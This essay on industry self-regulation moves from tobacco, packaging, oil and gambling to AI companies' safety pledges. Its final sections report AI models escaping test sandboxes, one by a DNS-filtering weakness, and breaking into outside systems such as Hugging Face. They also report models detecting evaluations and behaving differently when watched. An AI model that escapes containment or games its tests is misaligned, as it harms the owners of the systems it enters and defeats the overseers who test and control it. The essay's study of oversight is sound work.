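American film studios also adopted a code under threat of a law, and in their case the public may have been better off without the law. Dallas had an ordinance that let a city board decide which films were unsuitable for people under 16. In April 1968 the Supreme Court struck it down because its terms were too vague. On the same day, in a case about magazines, the Court ruled that a state could forbid selling minors some sexual material that adults were free to buy. A better-drafted film law might therefore survive, and other cities were likely to try one. That November the studios' trade association introduced national ratings, which cinemas agreed to apply.

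The alternative to industry film ratings was for officials in each city to decide who could see a film. Studios might then have avoided any subject that could offend the strictest city board. Ratings have drawbacks too, since the industry runs the ratings board and directors cut scenes to get a milder rating. But parents can watch a film and judge whether its rating was sensible. Car buyers, by contrast, cannot check an industry's average emissions, and few web users in 2000 knew that advertisers were tracking them.

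### Laws that were failing anyway

A proposed law that fails after an industry pledges to regulate itself might have failed anyway. Suppose ten proposed laws would each have a 30 percent chance of passing without a pledge, and the industry makes a pledge in every case. About seven would have failed without the pledges. If the pledges stop the other three, all ten laws fail after a pledge, but the pledges caused only about three of the failures.

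German officials had been debating the ordinance for eight years and had found it hard to write rules for reusing heat that suited every kind of plant, according to *The Rise and Fall of Voluntary Agreements in German Environmental Policy* (Töller, 2013). The tax was also in trouble because Germans were already paying a surcharge for unification, and by the time of the European Environment Agency's study its adoption was "very unlikely". The declaration may have given the government a respectable way to drop measures it could not have passed.

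Töller examined thirteen German environmental cases between 1977 and 2005, most of which involved at least one pledge, and found that business power alone did not explain why governments accepted pledges. European law mattered in ten of the cases. Germany had to report a planned rule on a product to Brussels and might then have to wait a year, while an informal promise needed no permission. The environment minister Klaus Töpfer gave this as one reason for relying on pledges to reduce CFCs. Party politics also mattered. Germany adopted an average of 6.8 environmental pledges a year while Angela Merkel was environment minister, and 1.7 under the Green minister who followed.

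In the United States, the presidency and the leadership of the FTC changed within a year of the advertisers' code, and Congress turned to other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Either change could have stopped a privacy law even if the industry had not promised to regulate itself.

A pledge can do damage even if a law eventually passes. Europe did set limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions, but not until the carmakers' ten years had run out. The best evidence of a pledge's effect comes from similar laws that were not replaced by one. Europe's exhaust rules of 1998 involved the same companies and institutions but no pledge in place of the directive, and Parliament made them stricter. This suggests that the carbon dioxide pledge did damage. There is no comparison as close for the other three cases.

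### Seven warning signs

Certain features of these pledges were visible at the time, or soon afterwards, to anyone who looked.

1. The industry makes its promise when a particular rule is close. Cigarette makers announced their code between the FTC's plan and its rule, and German industry made its declaration while the government was threatening a tax.
2. Somebody cites the pledge as a reason not to legislate. ACEA put this in the text of its commitment, and Swindle used the advertisers' code to argue against a law.
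3. The terms are too vague to check. The German promise of "up to 20 percent" is the plainest example.
4. No outsider verifies the results, and a company that breaks its word pays no penalty. The German declaration of 1995 had neither safeguard. The carmakers had a numerical target, but they reported it in a way that protected each company from blame.
5. Nearly everyone joins, because joining costs little. By 1996 the German pledge covered about 80 percent of industrial energy use, with targets that most associations expected to reach anyway. Wide membership is not a bad sign if the duties are costly.
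6. The pledge weakens once the threat has receded, as the cigarette code did when the companies dismantled its enforcement.
7. The industry resists a binding version of its own promise. Carmakers accepted 140 grams as a pledge and dreaded it as a directive. They had some reason to, since Parliament could have lowered the figure. But a company that means to keep a promise should lose little from a law that requires the same thing, and the law would bind its rivals too.

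These signs come from a few cases, most of them well known because the pledge disappointed people, so the signs may look more reliable than they are. German asbestos producers made an informal promise in the 1980s, while officials were considering a ban and the industry was warning of lost jobs. They kept it completely, and German construction had stopped using asbestos by the time the ban came. Film ratings also began under threat of a law, covered nearly all the major films and served as an argument against statutes. A pledge that many companies join when a law is threatened may well be taking the law's place, but that alone does not make it a bad idea. Vague terms, a lack of outside checks and weakening enforcement are better evidence that the industry will not keep its word.

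Sharma, Teret and Brownell (2010) asked what a good code would need. They compared the food industry's pledges with self-regulation in other industries, and judged tobacco an "abject failure" but forestry and marine fisheries more successful. Their eight standards include specific rules with a scientific basis, benchmarks set in advance, compulsory public reporting and evaluation by outsiders whom the industry does not pay. *Healthy people and healthy profits* sets out similar requirements. The German declaration of 1995 would have failed most of these requirements. The carmakers' pledge would have done better, because it had a target for 2008, an interim target for 2003 and regular reports.

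The standards overlap with the warning signs about vagueness and missing checks, but they do not cover the politics around a pledge. A legislature could still drop a stronger law because of a code that met all eight. The advertisers' code came fairly close to meeting them on paper, with specific duties and independent enforcement, and it still gave Swindle an argument against legislation. Unlike the seven signs, the standards also require that no single party dominate the writing of the rules. German ministries and industry kept environmental groups out of the talks in 1995, saying that including them would slow things down. The 1996 changes came only after those groups read the published text and objected.

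## How other industries made consumers responsible for harm

Besides making pledges about their own conduct, companies facing a new rule have argued that the harm depends on what their customers do. If smokers choose to smoke and picnickers drop the bottles, a law about cigarettes or bottles can seem misdirected.

The argument usually has four steps. First, a company attributes the harm to individual behaviour. The obvious remedy is then to inform or persuade individuals. If education can solve the problem, a rule about the product looks unnecessary. Finally, when someone who was harmed sues, the company can ask the court to blame that person. There is good evidence that companies have taken most of these steps, but much less that the message, as distinct from ordinary lobbying, kept a law from passing.

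### Reading documents and counting words

Researchers work mainly from advertisements, court records and internal papers, many of which became public through lawsuits. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, combined tobacco companies' documents with legal research and an analysis of media content. Close reading can uncover a plan, but researchers who expect to find one may pick quotations that fit.

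Counting words guards against this, because a computer treats every document alike. Risi and Proctor, in *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, analysed 318 closing arguments from 159 trials in Florida between 2008 and 2016. They gave each term a score from 0, if only the cigarette companies' lawyers used it, to 1, if only the smokers' lawyers did, and adjusted for how much each side spoke. "Customer" scored 0.94 and "passed away" scored 0.17. One lawyer's favourite phrase could distort the score, so they also checked whether the two sides differed consistently from trial to trial.

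Neither method can tell what jurors, voters or legislators made of the words.

### Tobacco: a right in public, a fault in court

Cigarette companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility". Friedman and colleagues found that the companies preferred "freedom of choice". In publicity this meant the liberty to smoke, but in court it meant that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries.

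Around the time cigarette companies were writing their 1964 advertising code, they were also planning how to use warning labels as a defence in future lawsuits. *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020) reports that this planning was under way within days of the Surgeon General's report. The companies' lawyers recommended a law that would put a warning on packets and leave advertising alone, and Congress passed one in 1965. A warning label leaves the cigarette unchanged and lets the company argue that the smoker knew the risk. In 1992 the Supreme Court gave the companies further protection by holding that federal labelling law overrode smokers' claims that companies had failed to warn them after 1969.

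The defence is legally called "assumption of risk". Daynard and Gottlieb explain in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* that the company must show that the smoker understood the risk, freely chose to run it and was willing to accept it. Traditionally, a company that proved all this paid nothing. Most American states now let the jury divide the blame, so a smoker whom the jury finds 40 percent responsible for $1 million in losses might receive $600,000. From the 1950s to the mid-1990s, the companies won nearly every case that individual smokers brought.

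In 1983 or 1984 a law firm defending a cigarette company ran mock trials to prepare for a coming case. It concluded that jurors were more likely to side with the company if they concentrated on the smoker's choices and history than if they concentrated on the safety of cigarettes or the company's conduct. The firm summed this up as "the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff". The smoker's relatives turned out to be the best witnesses for the defence, because they could testify that they had begged the smoker to stop.

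Risi and Proctor found the same strategy in the Florida trials decades later. The companies' lawyers talked about what "he" or "she" had decided, while the smokers' lawyers talked about what "they", the companies, had done. Yet the smokers' lawyers said "free choice" 450 times and the companies' lawyers only 32 times. The smokers' lawyers often quoted an admission in a 1980 industry document that "free choice" was no defence if the smoker was addicted. The companies' lawyers argued for free choice without the phrase, by describing a life full of decisions.

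Individual trials suited the tobacco companies. In 2000 a jury awarded $145 billion to Florida smokers as a group, but in 2006 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they must sue one at a time. By 2019 only about 250 cases had gone to trial, and each jury had heard a great deal about one smoker's habits.

Proctor has testified for smokers, and Daynard and Gottlieb worked to support lawsuits against the industry, so none of them is neutral. The word counts are public, so anyone can check them. Risi and Proctor did not compare the speeches with the verdicts, so we can't tell from the counts which words helped win cases.

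Evidence of deception seems to have weakened the tobacco industry's defence. In one 1996 trial, jurors saw evidence that Brown & Williamson had hidden what it knew about addiction, and they found for the smoker. In another trial that year, jurors did not see such evidence and found for the company. Other differences between the trials could explain the verdicts, but the industry's long run of victories ended after its internal papers became public.

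### Packaging: litterbugs and deposits

In 1953 Vermont banned the sale of beer in non-refillable bottles. That year, businessmen from the drinks and packaging industries founded Keep America Beautiful, a group that campaigned against litter. According to the Small Planet Institute (2016), the industry lobbied hard against the Vermont law, which was no longer in force four years later. Keep America Beautiful meanwhile popularised the word "litterbug". Its *Key Milestones in Our History* lists its first national public service announcement in 1956 and an anti-litter campaign in 1967 starring Lassie, the television dog. The campaigns presented litter as a problem of bad manners that educating citizens would solve.

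A deposit adds a few cents to the price of a drink, which the buyer gets back by returning the container. This gives even people who don't care about litter a reason to return it, and if they drop it anyway, someone else may pick it up for the money. But deposits also cost drinks companies money. Gardiner's *Inside Plastic Executives' Late-20th-Century Campaign to Blame Consumers for Their Industry's Waste* describes how the congressman Paul McCloskey warned packaging executives in 1969 that Congress would probably soon consider a five-cent deposit, and told them to reduce the amount of waste, not just dispose of it. On Earth Day in 1971, Keep America Beautiful launched its best-known advertisement, in which an actor of Italian descent, dressed as a Native American, wept over pollution.

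Some of Keep America Beautiful's allies came to see the education and the lobbying as parts of one effort. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society resigned from its advisory board after some of the group's leaders opposed deposit laws, according to EBSCO's *Keep America Beautiful Is Founded*. The Environmental Protection Agency left the board in August 1976, and more than a dozen environmental and citizens' groups had withdrawn by October. In November, voters in Michigan and Maine approved deposit laws, according to the Container Recycling Institute's *Keeping America Befuddled* (2006).

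Two decades of anti-litter campaigns had therefore not persuaded those voters that a deposit was unnecessary. The industry had more success elsewhere, and only ten American states have deposit laws. Lobbying may explain more of this success than advertising. The Conservation Law Foundation's *Big Beverage Playbook to Avoid Responsibility* cites an estimate that the industry outspent supporters of deposits by as much as 30 to 1 between 1991 and 2011. The foundation campaigns for deposits, as do several of the groups that have written this history. But the industry doesn't dispute that it helped educate consumers. The American Beverage Association's *Keeping America Beautiful for Generations to Come* describes working with the campaign since the mid-1960s to "educate consumers" and sponsor clean-ups.

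Drinks companies resisted an effective policy. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Beyond recycling* reports research showing that deposit laws dramatically increase how many containers people recycle and reduce litter. A 2019 newspaper report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser found that drinks companies were still paying for litter clean-ups and school recycling parties while not supporting deposit laws. The argument that consumers were responsible for litter was less useful to the companies in court, because a dropped bottle seldom injures anyone who could sue.

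### Oil: consumer demand and the carbon footprint

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, compared what ExxonMobil told the public with what its scientists wrote. They analyzed 76 New York Times advertisements written in the style of opinion articles, 32 internal documents and 72 scientific articles, all about climate change. They used word scores like those in the Florida study and a program that sorts words into topics based on which words often occur together. They then read the advertisements to see how the words were used in context.

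Their counts give these rates per 10,000 words:

| Term | Advertisements | Internal documents | Scientific articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "demand" | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| "consumers" | 6.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "risk" or "risks" | 14.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| "fossil fuel" | 2.6 | 20.6 | 5.0 |

In its internal documents, the company attributed carbon dioxide to burning fossil fuel, but in its advertisements it attributed growing emissions to the world's demand for energy and presented itself as meeting that demand. A 2007 advertisement suggested simple steps readers could take, such as using electricity wisely and improving their cars' mileage. In a single sentence of a 2000 advertisement, the company promoted voluntary effort through conservation and efficient technology and discouraged regulation that might prove "wasteful or counterproductive".

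Some of the difference comes from the kind of document. "Fossil fuel combustion" is a natural phrase for a scientist explaining where carbon dioxide comes from, but not for an advertisement aimed at general readers. The plural "fossil fuels" was more common in the advertisements than in the scientific articles, and one advertisement used it to argue that society had to rely on them. The counts make sense only in context. They show that the company emphasised different things in public, but don't prove that it meant to mislead.

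ExxonMobil called the paper "part of a litigation strategy", according to BNN Bloomberg's *It's Not Just Up to You to Solve Climate Change*. The company also objected that a backer of the study was financing climate lawsuits and that Oreskes had an undisclosed connection with a law firm involved in them. These objections are reasons to check the paper's interpretation carefully, but they don't change its counts.

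Supran and Oreskes report that BP first popularised the personal "carbon footprint" between 2004 and 2006, in an advertising campaign that cost more than $100 million a year. The footprint is a sensible measure, and people do cause emissions when they drive, but it assigns those emissions to the driver and none to the company that sold the petrol.

In 2018, a lawyer for Chevron argued in court that the cause of climate change was energy use and "the way people are living their lives". Californian cities had sued Chevron and four other oil companies over the costs of climate change. The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to blame those who had "supplied what we demanded". The judge also held that the problem belonged to the other branches of government. An appeals court set the dismissal aside in 2020 over a question of jurisdiction.

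Some experimental evidence bears on the third step. Supran and Oreskes cite a study in which messages about individual behaviour made people less willing to support candidates who favoured climate action and less willing to change their own behaviour. Other experiments have found that thinking about one's own efforts rarely reduces support for climate policy, so the effect probably depends on the message.

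### Gambling: advice to stop

Gambling companies tell customers to "gamble responsibly", just as drinks companies tell them to "drink responsibly". *Pills and the damage done* points out that such slogans are deliberately vague about what counts as responsible behaviour. The gambling slogan implies that a customer who loses too much money has been irresponsible, but it doesn't specify how much is too much.

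The message also suggests that the harm comes from an unusual kind of customer. Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, used this argument when people became addicted to it. A member of the Sackler family, which owned the company, wanted it to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible". If addiction comes from the user's personality, there is little reason to change the pill or the slot machine, and the remedy is to find and treat the few who can't cope.

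Researchers can test a gambling message by showing it to a random half of a group of gamblers, which they can't do with fifty years of litter campaigns. British bookmakers had widely used the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", for a time with "fun" in the largest letters. In online experiments published in 2022, Philip Newall and colleagues tested the slogan on gamblers who could bet real money, and found no evidence that it reduced betting. A short experiment could miss a delayed effect, such as a gambler deciding weeks later to set a limit. Still, a message with no visible effect on the people who see it is a poor reason to leave the product as it is.

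Betting shops displayed slogans about responsible gambling, but the British government still changed the product. In 2019 it cut the maximum stake on betting-shop machines from £100 to £2, which bookmakers had opposed. A stake limit protects gamblers even if they ignore the slogans.

Courts have tended to leave losses with the gambler. Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to stop taking his bets, but its staff failed to do so and he lost about £2 million. In 2008 the English Court of Appeal denied him compensation because it accepted that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway.

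### Does fixing the individual distract from fixing the system?

Some behavioural scientists with no product to protect have promoted individual remedies. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* that this has unintentionally helped companies that do have products to protect. An "i-frame" policy helps individuals act better within the existing system, for example by putting calorie counts on menus. An "s-frame" policy changes the system through taxes, regulation or product design.

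Both researchers had long believed that i-frame policies could solve major social problems cheaply, but they now call this a mistake. *The i-frame and the s-frame* describes the results of such policies as "disappointingly modest", but gives more weight to a second problem. When scientists keep offering individual remedies, they lead others to see the problem as an individual one, which draws attention and support away from systemic reform, as corporate opponents of reform have wanted.

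In replies that the journal printed with the article, some researchers pointed out that the two kinds of policy can work together. A deposit law changes the system, but it succeeds only if people return their bottles, and publicity can tell them where. A law can make carmakers fit seat belts, but drivers still have to fasten them.

The disagreement is about whether individual remedies replace systemic ones in practice. The experiments on nudges and taxes suggest that they sometimes do, at least in people's stated preferences, and that telling people how little a nudge achieves can prevent this. It also matters who offers the remedy. A health department can pay for anti-smoking advertisements while raising tobacco tax, but a company that pays for education while lobbying against the tax is offering education in place of the tax.

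Cars show that even when consumers cause a harm, changing the product can prevent more of it than trying to change their behavior. According to *Corporate practices and health*, carmakers long avoided stricter rules by blaming drivers, including in disputes over seat belts and airbags. Suppose careless drivers did cause all of 1,000 crashes, each with a 10 percent chance of killing one person. On average, 100 people would die. A campaign that prevented 5 percent of the crashes would save 5 of them. Safer cars that halved the chance of death would save 50, even if no one drove any better. Doing both would save between 52 and 53.

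### When the user is fairly responsible

Users are sometimes responsible for harm. A reasonable test is whether they know the risk, can control it, and bear it themselves. These conditions are close to the ones courts apply in assumption of risk.

People who have heard that a product is dangerous don't necessarily understand the risk. Daynard and Gottlieb cite a 1999 survey in which only 40 percent of American smokers thought their risk of cancer was above average, although nearly all smokers had presumably seen the warning on the packet. Courts have often asked whether the person understood the particular danger that caused the injury, and a company that has publicly denied that danger cannot easily claim that its customers understood it.

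Control is a matter of degree. Millions of addicted smokers have quit, but quitting is much harder for them than for someone who has smoked twice. Most addicted smokers began as teenagers, before they were legally old enough to sign a contract. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A person may knowingly and freely do something that harms others, but cannot consent on their behalf.

| | Knows the risk | Can control it | Bears it |
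|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who plays a rough sport | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Smoker | In general, but often not their own odds | Less so once addicted | Mostly, though others breathe the smoke |
| Buyer of a throwaway bottle | Yes | Can bin it, but may find no refillable one on sale | Hardly at all |
| Driver buying petrol | Broadly | Partly, depending on other transport | Only a tiny share |
| Gambler | Depends on whether the odds are clear | Most can, but an addicted gambler may not | Partly, since families lose too |

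Most of these users fall somewhere in the middle, which is an argument for dividing responsibility, as many American juries now do. Failing the test doesn't by itself justify a rule about the product either, because the rule might cost too much or work badly. But customers' choices don't fully excuse a company when those customers lacked the knowledge or the control, or when somebody else got hurt.

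### Two warning signs about users

Two more warning signs can join the seven that came from industries' pledges.

8. The company explains harm by misuse or choice. Cigarette companies, Purdue and carmakers all did this. On its own the sign is weak, because people do misuse products and sometimes the explanation is true. It becomes more serious when the "misuse" is common, or when the company designed or advertised the product in a way that encouraged it.
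9. The company promotes user education while resisting changes to the product. Drinks companies paid for litter campaigns and fought deposits, and ExxonMobil recommended saving energy while arguing against regulation. This sign is stronger, because a company that simply believed in education would have no need to oppose the other remedy. It could still have an honest objection to a particular rule, such as its cost, so it is worth checking whether the company has supported any change to the product that would protect a careless user.

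## Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

Because AI companies do much of their promised testing in private, outsiders usually have to start from what the companies choose to publish.

### Scoring the White House signers

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. They split the eight pledges into 30 smaller promises, each taken word for word from the text. A company got one point for each promise it had publicly documented by the end of 2024. Only material the companies had released themselves counted, so leaks and newspaper investigations did not affect the scores.

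The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that joined that September averaged 45. Part of this gap may come from pledges that didn't fit the later signers, since some companies that build few models of their own had promised to guard model weights. Early joiners also did better in the electricity industry's Climate Challenge.

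The scores for individual promises are more revealing than the totals:

| Promise | Signers with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
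| Test for every risk that the pledge lists | 2 |
| Empower its safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. They all got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test their models directly, and only Google and Inflection could show that their safety teams had real authority.

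The pledge to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, at 92 percent. Half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and automatically got full marks, but the other half still averaged 84 percent.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Eleven companies had published no evidence, and the best three had each documented two of the three promises. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only 17 percent fits their other results, because with eleven companies at zero and none above two thirds, the average can't exceed 21 percent.

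All 30 promises count equally towards the total score. Seven concern public reporting and three concern the security of model weights, so a company could score 90 percent with no evidence that it protects its weights. Readers worried mainly about theft of a dangerous model can use the weight security score instead of the total.

### What a point is worth

Two of the researchers scored every promise separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if they had answered yes or no at random. The team settled the rest by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the pledges. Meta, for example, had promised to work on "protecting children". The researchers gave it the point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some child abuse material impossible to detect.

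A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. A point is also weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because it usually rests on the company's own description of what it does, so actual compliance could be higher or lower than 53 percent.

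The companies' own accounts were more favourable. Six of the seven original signers described their progress to Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, and all six reported testing their latest systems internally and externally before release. None mentioned an audit. Wang and colleagues found only two companies that had tested for every risk on the White House's list. Both findings can be true, since a company can test every model without testing for every risk. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate committee that AI companies were putting release ahead of rigorous testing.

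### Companies as their own judges

A broader assessment by Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, was much harsher. Rost rated the White House and Seoul pledges, together with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on six requirements that political theorists set for legitimate authority. The voluntary commitments failed four of the six. None of the five other arrangements compared, which included the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices, failed more than one.

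One of the six requirements is accountability, which Rost divides into three conditions. Outsiders must be able to see what the company does, a body must be able to make it explain itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices got the top rating because the regulator can demand evidence, hold public hearings and order recalls. AI companies got the lowest because they decide what to disclose, answer to no outside body and face no penalty. The claim that they face no penalty is slightly too strong, since the FTC might act against some broken promises.

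Rost mainly objects that the companies define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. In an invented example, a company promises never to release a model that can break into well-defended networks. It builds ten practice networks and decides that five successful break-ins would be too many. Its model manages four, so the company releases it and has kept its promise. A competitor that had set the limit at three would have had to hold the same model back. Rost cites a review in which METR, a research group that tests AI models, found no common threshold for a dangerous capability across the companies' policies.

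OpenAI can therefore have the best score from Wang and colleagues and still belong to a system that Rost considers a failure. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company had documented particular actions, while Rost checked whether anyone outside the companies could have made them act. Even a company that kept all its promises would do no better on Rost's measure.

Rost's ratings have limits too. One person assigned all of them, and they cover the companies as a group, so they don't distinguish a company that behaves better than the rest. Rost also concedes that the comparison cannot show whether the commitments fail because they are voluntary or because the newest models are so capable that any overseer would struggle to evaluate them. Rost credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required.

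### Rules that change

A company that writes its own rules can decide which products those rules cover. In April 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models without the safety report that usually comes with its releases. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Seven months earlier Ben Buchanan, an adviser to President Biden, had singled out publishing such reports as a promise that companies had "lived up to".

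Whether OpenAI broke its White House pledge depends on what "current industry frontier" means. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than that frontier, and gave GPT-4 as an example of a model at the frontier. If the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, GPT-4.1 was probably covered. If it moves as the industry advances, OpenAI had no duty to report on a model that trailed the best ones, and a growing number of widely used models would fall outside the pledge.

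Companies can also rewrite their rules. Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, and outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments. Rost points out that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision.

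A serious argument for such a change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the rivals may take the lead and the world may be no safer. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that senior staff at several leading AI companies acknowledged in July 2026 that they faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is usually when rivals are close behind, so a company that drops the promise because of competition gives it up for the very situation in which it was needed.

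A company can avoid openly breaking its safety framework by including a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. If every careful company has such a clause, one developer that skips the safeguards can free all the others from their commitments.

When a company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has released a model without them, the harm depends on the danger those safeguards address. Once any criminal can use a rival's model to plan a cyberattack, one company's refusal to help with cyberattacks prevents less harm. But a rival's release doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape during testing, so it doesn't justify relaxing the safeguards against escape.

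### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made real sacrifices for safety in the summer and autumn of 2026. The episode began in July, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, during an internal test of hacking ability. They got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Researchers took about a week to notice, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, 杨's report for a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but it had underestimated the system and did not use them in that test.

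In early August OpenAI reported that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI uses this label for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Its safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it had paused Astra's training for more than two weeks, and its largest training runs were still on hold.

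OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, at first to a limited set of organisations. It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

On 20 September another model escaped its sandbox while working on a research task. It had no direct access to the internet, but it used a weakness in how the sandbox filtered DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that five days later OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its newest models, along with any internal use in which they operated other software. Its public products kept running. The company also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned to start again with more safety measures.

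On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the company's return to frontier training, so the second pause lasted about four weeks at most.

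Through these decisions, OpenAI lost weeks in a race with close competitors and held back a finished product. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring introduced in August added computing overhead of about 20 percent. As in Glachant's model, a company's signature proves little, but an expensive pause is better evidence. In August, OpenAI also treated an uncertain test result as a reason to slow down, which counts against the suspicion that companies always interpret their own tests in their own favour.

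It is harder to know why OpenAI acted. Fear of a new federal law can't be the whole explanation, because President Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in September. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers also has to think about lawsuits, customers and its own staff. OpenAI had apparently been less careful before the accident. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule.

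Anthropic also set aside some product work and training after disclosing that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some of its training environments and paused training it considered inessential.

Outsiders still could not check any of these judgements. OpenAI itself set the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and could have set it lower.

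### Outside evaluators on the inside

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment that day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but, as Lau and colleagues note, did not announce similar commitments.

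This promise does more to solve the problem of self-assessment than anything in the 2023 or 2024 pledges. An evaluator who works inside a company can see which tests it ran and which it skipped, and can ask why it set the threshold at five break-ins rather than three. Such an evaluator might also have noticed sooner that OpenAI was running the July test without its monitoring tools.

How much this helps depends on the terms. An evaluator who can speak only to the company's managers is close to a consultant. The arrangement would be stronger if someone other than the company chose the evaluators, and if the evaluators could publish a disagreement without the company's permission. Even then, they would satisfy only some of Rost's conditions for accountability, because they could expose a bad decision but not stop it. The company could also withdraw their access, as Rost observes of the UK's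 AI Security Institute, which tests models before release only if their makers agree. The accord the companies signed at the White House later that month added outside auditors but no penalty.

Embedded evaluators could also get misleading test results, because models that detect they are being evaluated can change their behaviour. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected evaluation with up to 80 percent accuracy. A model could therefore behave well in a test and badly afterwards, even if the evaluator is honest and has full access.

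### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money as a result. Their evidence includes the essay, the same-day public replies from the other three companies' leaders, and the staff statement of July.

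The plaintiffs object that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They have no objection to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control safety.

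The suit has obvious weak points. Four executives who publicly express the same opinion have not necessarily made an agreement, and two of the four announced no commitment of their own. The July statement called on the government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development, the kind of request the plaintiffs say they accept. The companies could also argue that customers benefit from a safer product even if it improves more slowly.

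Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and suggested in his essay that the government could mediate talks between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. The cigarette makers of 1964 had been more cautious and cleared their code with the Justice Department first.

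Even if the suit fails, it exposes a weakness in pledges that have no law behind them. Suppose a month's pause costs a company $50 million if its rivals pause too, and $300 million if they use the month to win its customers. A company willing to spend $100 million on safety would join a general pause but would not pause alone. Competition law allows it to pause alone, but may forbid it from agreeing with its rivals on a general pause. If companies come to fear such suits, they will tend to promise only what each can afford to do alone, which will exclude the most expensive forms of restraint.

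A statute that required every developer to pause under the same conditions would avoid this, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves. An exemption would also help, but there is good reason to keep it narrow, since rivals allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products might also find ways to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Maxwell and colleagues' model supports letting firms coordinate their pledges, but it assumes that the firms will keep them.

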